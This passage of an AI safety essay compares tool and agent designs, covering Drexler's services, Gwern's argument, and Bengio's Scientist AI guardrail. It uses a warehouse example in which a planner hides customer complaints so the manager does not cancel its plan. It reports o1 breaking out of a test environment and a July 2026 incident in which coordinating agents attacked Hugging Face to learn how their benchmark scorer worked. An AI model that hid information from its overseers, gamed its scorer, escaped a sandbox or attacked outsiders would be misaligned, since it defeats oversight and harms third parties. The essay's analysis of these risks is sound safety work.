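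He gave the example of a planning service asked to cure cancer. The service might stop after producing its plan, but the plan could still involve human extinction and deceiving anyone who might prevent it. Shah accepted the point and said the instrumental goals had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan. He thought this would make them easier to address but could not say exactly why. He and Dai agreed that the point was important and that Drexler's arguments on it were not strong enough to convince everyone.

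Suppose a planning service runs for ten seconds and then stops, but its plan has to maximise the warehouse's deliveries over a year. Its best ordinary plan delivers 97 parcels a day, or 35,405 in total. There is a 10% chance that the manager will read customers' complaints on the first morning and cancel the plan, leaving no deliveries that year, which lowers the expected total to about 31,900. If the service can add a step that prevents cancellation by hiding the complaints, but reduces deliveries by 100 parcels, the expected total rises to 35,305. The service therefore selects the plan that hides the complaints, which protects the plan from cancellation even though the service's own survival is not part of its objective.

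Limits on computing time do not prevent this. The plan must also have a short enough horizon, or a narrow enough set of possible steps, to exclude interference with the manager. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai was imagining a developer who had removed human review to build an agent quickly.

Shah also doubted that collections of services would stay competitive. Training one system on a whole task had already beaten hand-structured approaches in vision and language, and he expected a single general agent to outperform separate services at most tasks once developers could build one. Language models have since supported part of this view, because one model can now translate, write programs and answer questions. But a model with broad abilities may still do only what a user asks, so this is better evidence against specialised services than against services that carry out bounded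 tasks.

### Why agents may replace tools

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why people would connect capable tools to the means of acting. The first is economic. A person who approves each trade limits how fast a trading program can run (Amdahl's law), so a rival that trades without approval can go faster. People may also add less as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, players at first used programs mainly to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, the people's mistakes increasingly decided the games.

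The second reason is that agents can learn better. A system that chooses which examples to study, how long to think about a question or which experiment to run can do better than one that just uses what it is given. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

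Both arguments explain why developers want to connect the parts, but the second has little bearing on general goal pursuit. Many of the "actions" in Gwern's examples are internal to a calculation, such as directing attention to part of an image or choosing a training setting. Suppose the warehouse model can choose which of ten roads to measure each night. It can learn faster and become more accurate by choosing the roads where its predictions are least certain, but selecting from ten roads is a very limited sort of agency. The economic argument matters more here because it gives companies a reason to remove the person who approves actions in the world.

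Demand has largely gone as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies deliberately make their systems more agentic because users want that. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

A planner might even recommend the connection. *Tools want to become agents* supposes that a user asks an AI for the best realistic plan to reach some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else the user has, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. The AI can propose this only if its search includes plans of that sort. A route finder would never propose it, but a general adviser could, even without any wish to be free.

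Keeping planners unconnected may also create danger later. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models which only make plans would accelerate later agents, because the first agent to appear could use plans far better than any it could make itself. The essay considers whether people should slow down work on planners and speed up work on agents, so that agents arrive before the gap between the two grows too large. Its premise fits the master program, which has no skill of its own and is as capable as the predictor it queries. But following this suggestion would give developers more agents sooner, for a benefit that nobody has measured.

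### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to keep the predictor separate even as companies build agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out his plan for a "Scientist AI" with two main parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. One proposed use is as a guardrail that checks the actions of more agentic systems.

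Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Its overview lists three pillars of agency, including affordances (what a system is able to do) and goal-directedness. LawZero's design principle is that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one future to another.

The training method is supposed to ensure this. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". It can then treat human writing as evidence to explain, without adopting the writers' goals. Training also has consequence invariance, meaning that the predictor gets no reward for the effects of its answers.

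A forecast that influences its own result shows why this is useful. Suppose the warehouse model forecasts how many parcels a new driver will deliver. If it forecasts 60, the manager loads a full van and the driver delivers between 50 and 70. If it forecasts 20, the manager loads only 20 parcels and the driver delivers exactly 20. Training that scores the model on what happens after the manager reads the forecast would favour 20, because the manager's response makes that forecast exactly right. Training on records of earlier drivers, made before any forecast existed, would favour something near 60.

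This is a more careful version of the separation that made Byrnes optimistic about world models. LawZero's researchers go further, arguing mathematically that under stated conditions the training method is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and that nothing in the training rewards such dishonesty.

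The broader system may still act, for example by searching or using tools. Separate code that people can inspect handles those actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that it judges too risky. In the master program, a similar check could replace the `execute` line:

```
if (risk($leading_action) < $limit) { execute($leading_action); }
```

The safety of the whole system depends on whether the predictor is honest, how much risk the limit allows, and how hard the planner searches. Suppose the limit allows actions with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. A system that takes 10,000 actions a day will take a million in 100 days. If every action carries the full permitted risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. A planner that compares many actions will also tend to find those whose danger the guardrail underestimates, as the earlier planner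 found wrongly scored delivery plans. The guardrail can underestimate danger even when the predictor is honest.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues more broadly that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as an agent, and that the method for building one would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. This becomes a problem once many people use the predictor, because its answers will then affect traffic, prices and elections. A forecast that ignores those effects may be wrong, and including them requires the system to represent its own influence. The system still has this influence under consequence invariance, which removes only the reward for using it.

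Bengio does not claim that the design is enough by itself. In an interview described by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he warned that people could misuse even a safe method, as Karnofsky had worried in 2011. He also acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

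### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, connected AI agents attacked an outside company in pursuit of a narrow score. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

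Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their records and reject answers not obtained in the intended way. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the answers the agents already had would have been enough to pass.

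Working together also changed what the agents could do. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone. Each agent's score covered only its own task, so an engineer considering one agent at a time would not have predicted this behaviour. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote that the year's incidents included agents coordinating towards goals nobody had specified.

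Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and, because the records were so long, left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They were also missing a small fraction of the investigated agents' activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. These limits make the exact counts less certain but do not put the attack itself in doubt.

The incident is strong evidence that a narrow score does not keep generally capable agents within their task. A benchmark score does not refer to any outside company, but the agents could understand documents about the scorer, write programs and plan over several days, so attacking that company became one way they could pursue the score. Their objective was narrow like the warehouse improver's, but their knowledge and search space were broader.

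The agents were already generally competent before they found each other, so connecting them combined existing planners and did not create one from parts that could not plan. Their behaviour is therefore not evidence that a narrow part would behave the same way. If 1,200 copies of AlphaDev had been able to leave each other messages, they could not have read a request for help or acted on it, because they could only add instructions to a short program. The messages would have made no difference unless someone had written code to use them.

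### Where the warehouse gains each capacity

The warehouse agent can already do things that its parts can't do alone. To choose a road, it needs the world model to predict what would happen on each one and the utility function to score those outcomes. Each connection between parts adds a limited capacity.

| Connection | What it supplies | What keeps it narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners and records to the world model | Observations | They cover only parcels, vans and roads |
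| Improver to the world model | Better understanding | The held-out records contain only past deliveries |
| World model to the planner | Awareness of what each plan would lead to | The model is accurate only about deliveries |
| Utility function to the planner | A goal | It counts one day's parcels |
| Planner to the drivers | A means of carrying out plans | The list contains only delivery plans |
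| Results back to the records | A chance to correct mistakes | The agent uses the results only to choose among the same plans |

Suppose the company makes three changes over the following year. It replaces the world model with a general language model, which forecasts customers' behaviour better. It changes the utility function to count a whole year's parcels, so that the planner stops exhausting the drivers to meet today's total. It also lets the planner send emails and spend money, to save the manager's time.

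Each change has a sensible purpose, and any one of them alone leaves an important limit in place. With only a better world model, the planner could still choose only routes. A longer horizon would not help the planner hide complaints if no plan on its list involved the manager's email. Permission to send emails would be risky straight away, but an agent whose world model covered only deliveries would use it badly. With all three changes, the agent could predict that the manager might cancel its plan, count the parcels that would be lost as a result, and send a message to prevent the cancellation.

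The improver could make the first change without the company deciding on it if its search space included general language models and one of them scored best on the held-out records. Its metric would still be forecasting accuracy. The engineer would have to inspect the connection to the planner again before installing the new model, because a limit that depended on poor forecasts would be gone.
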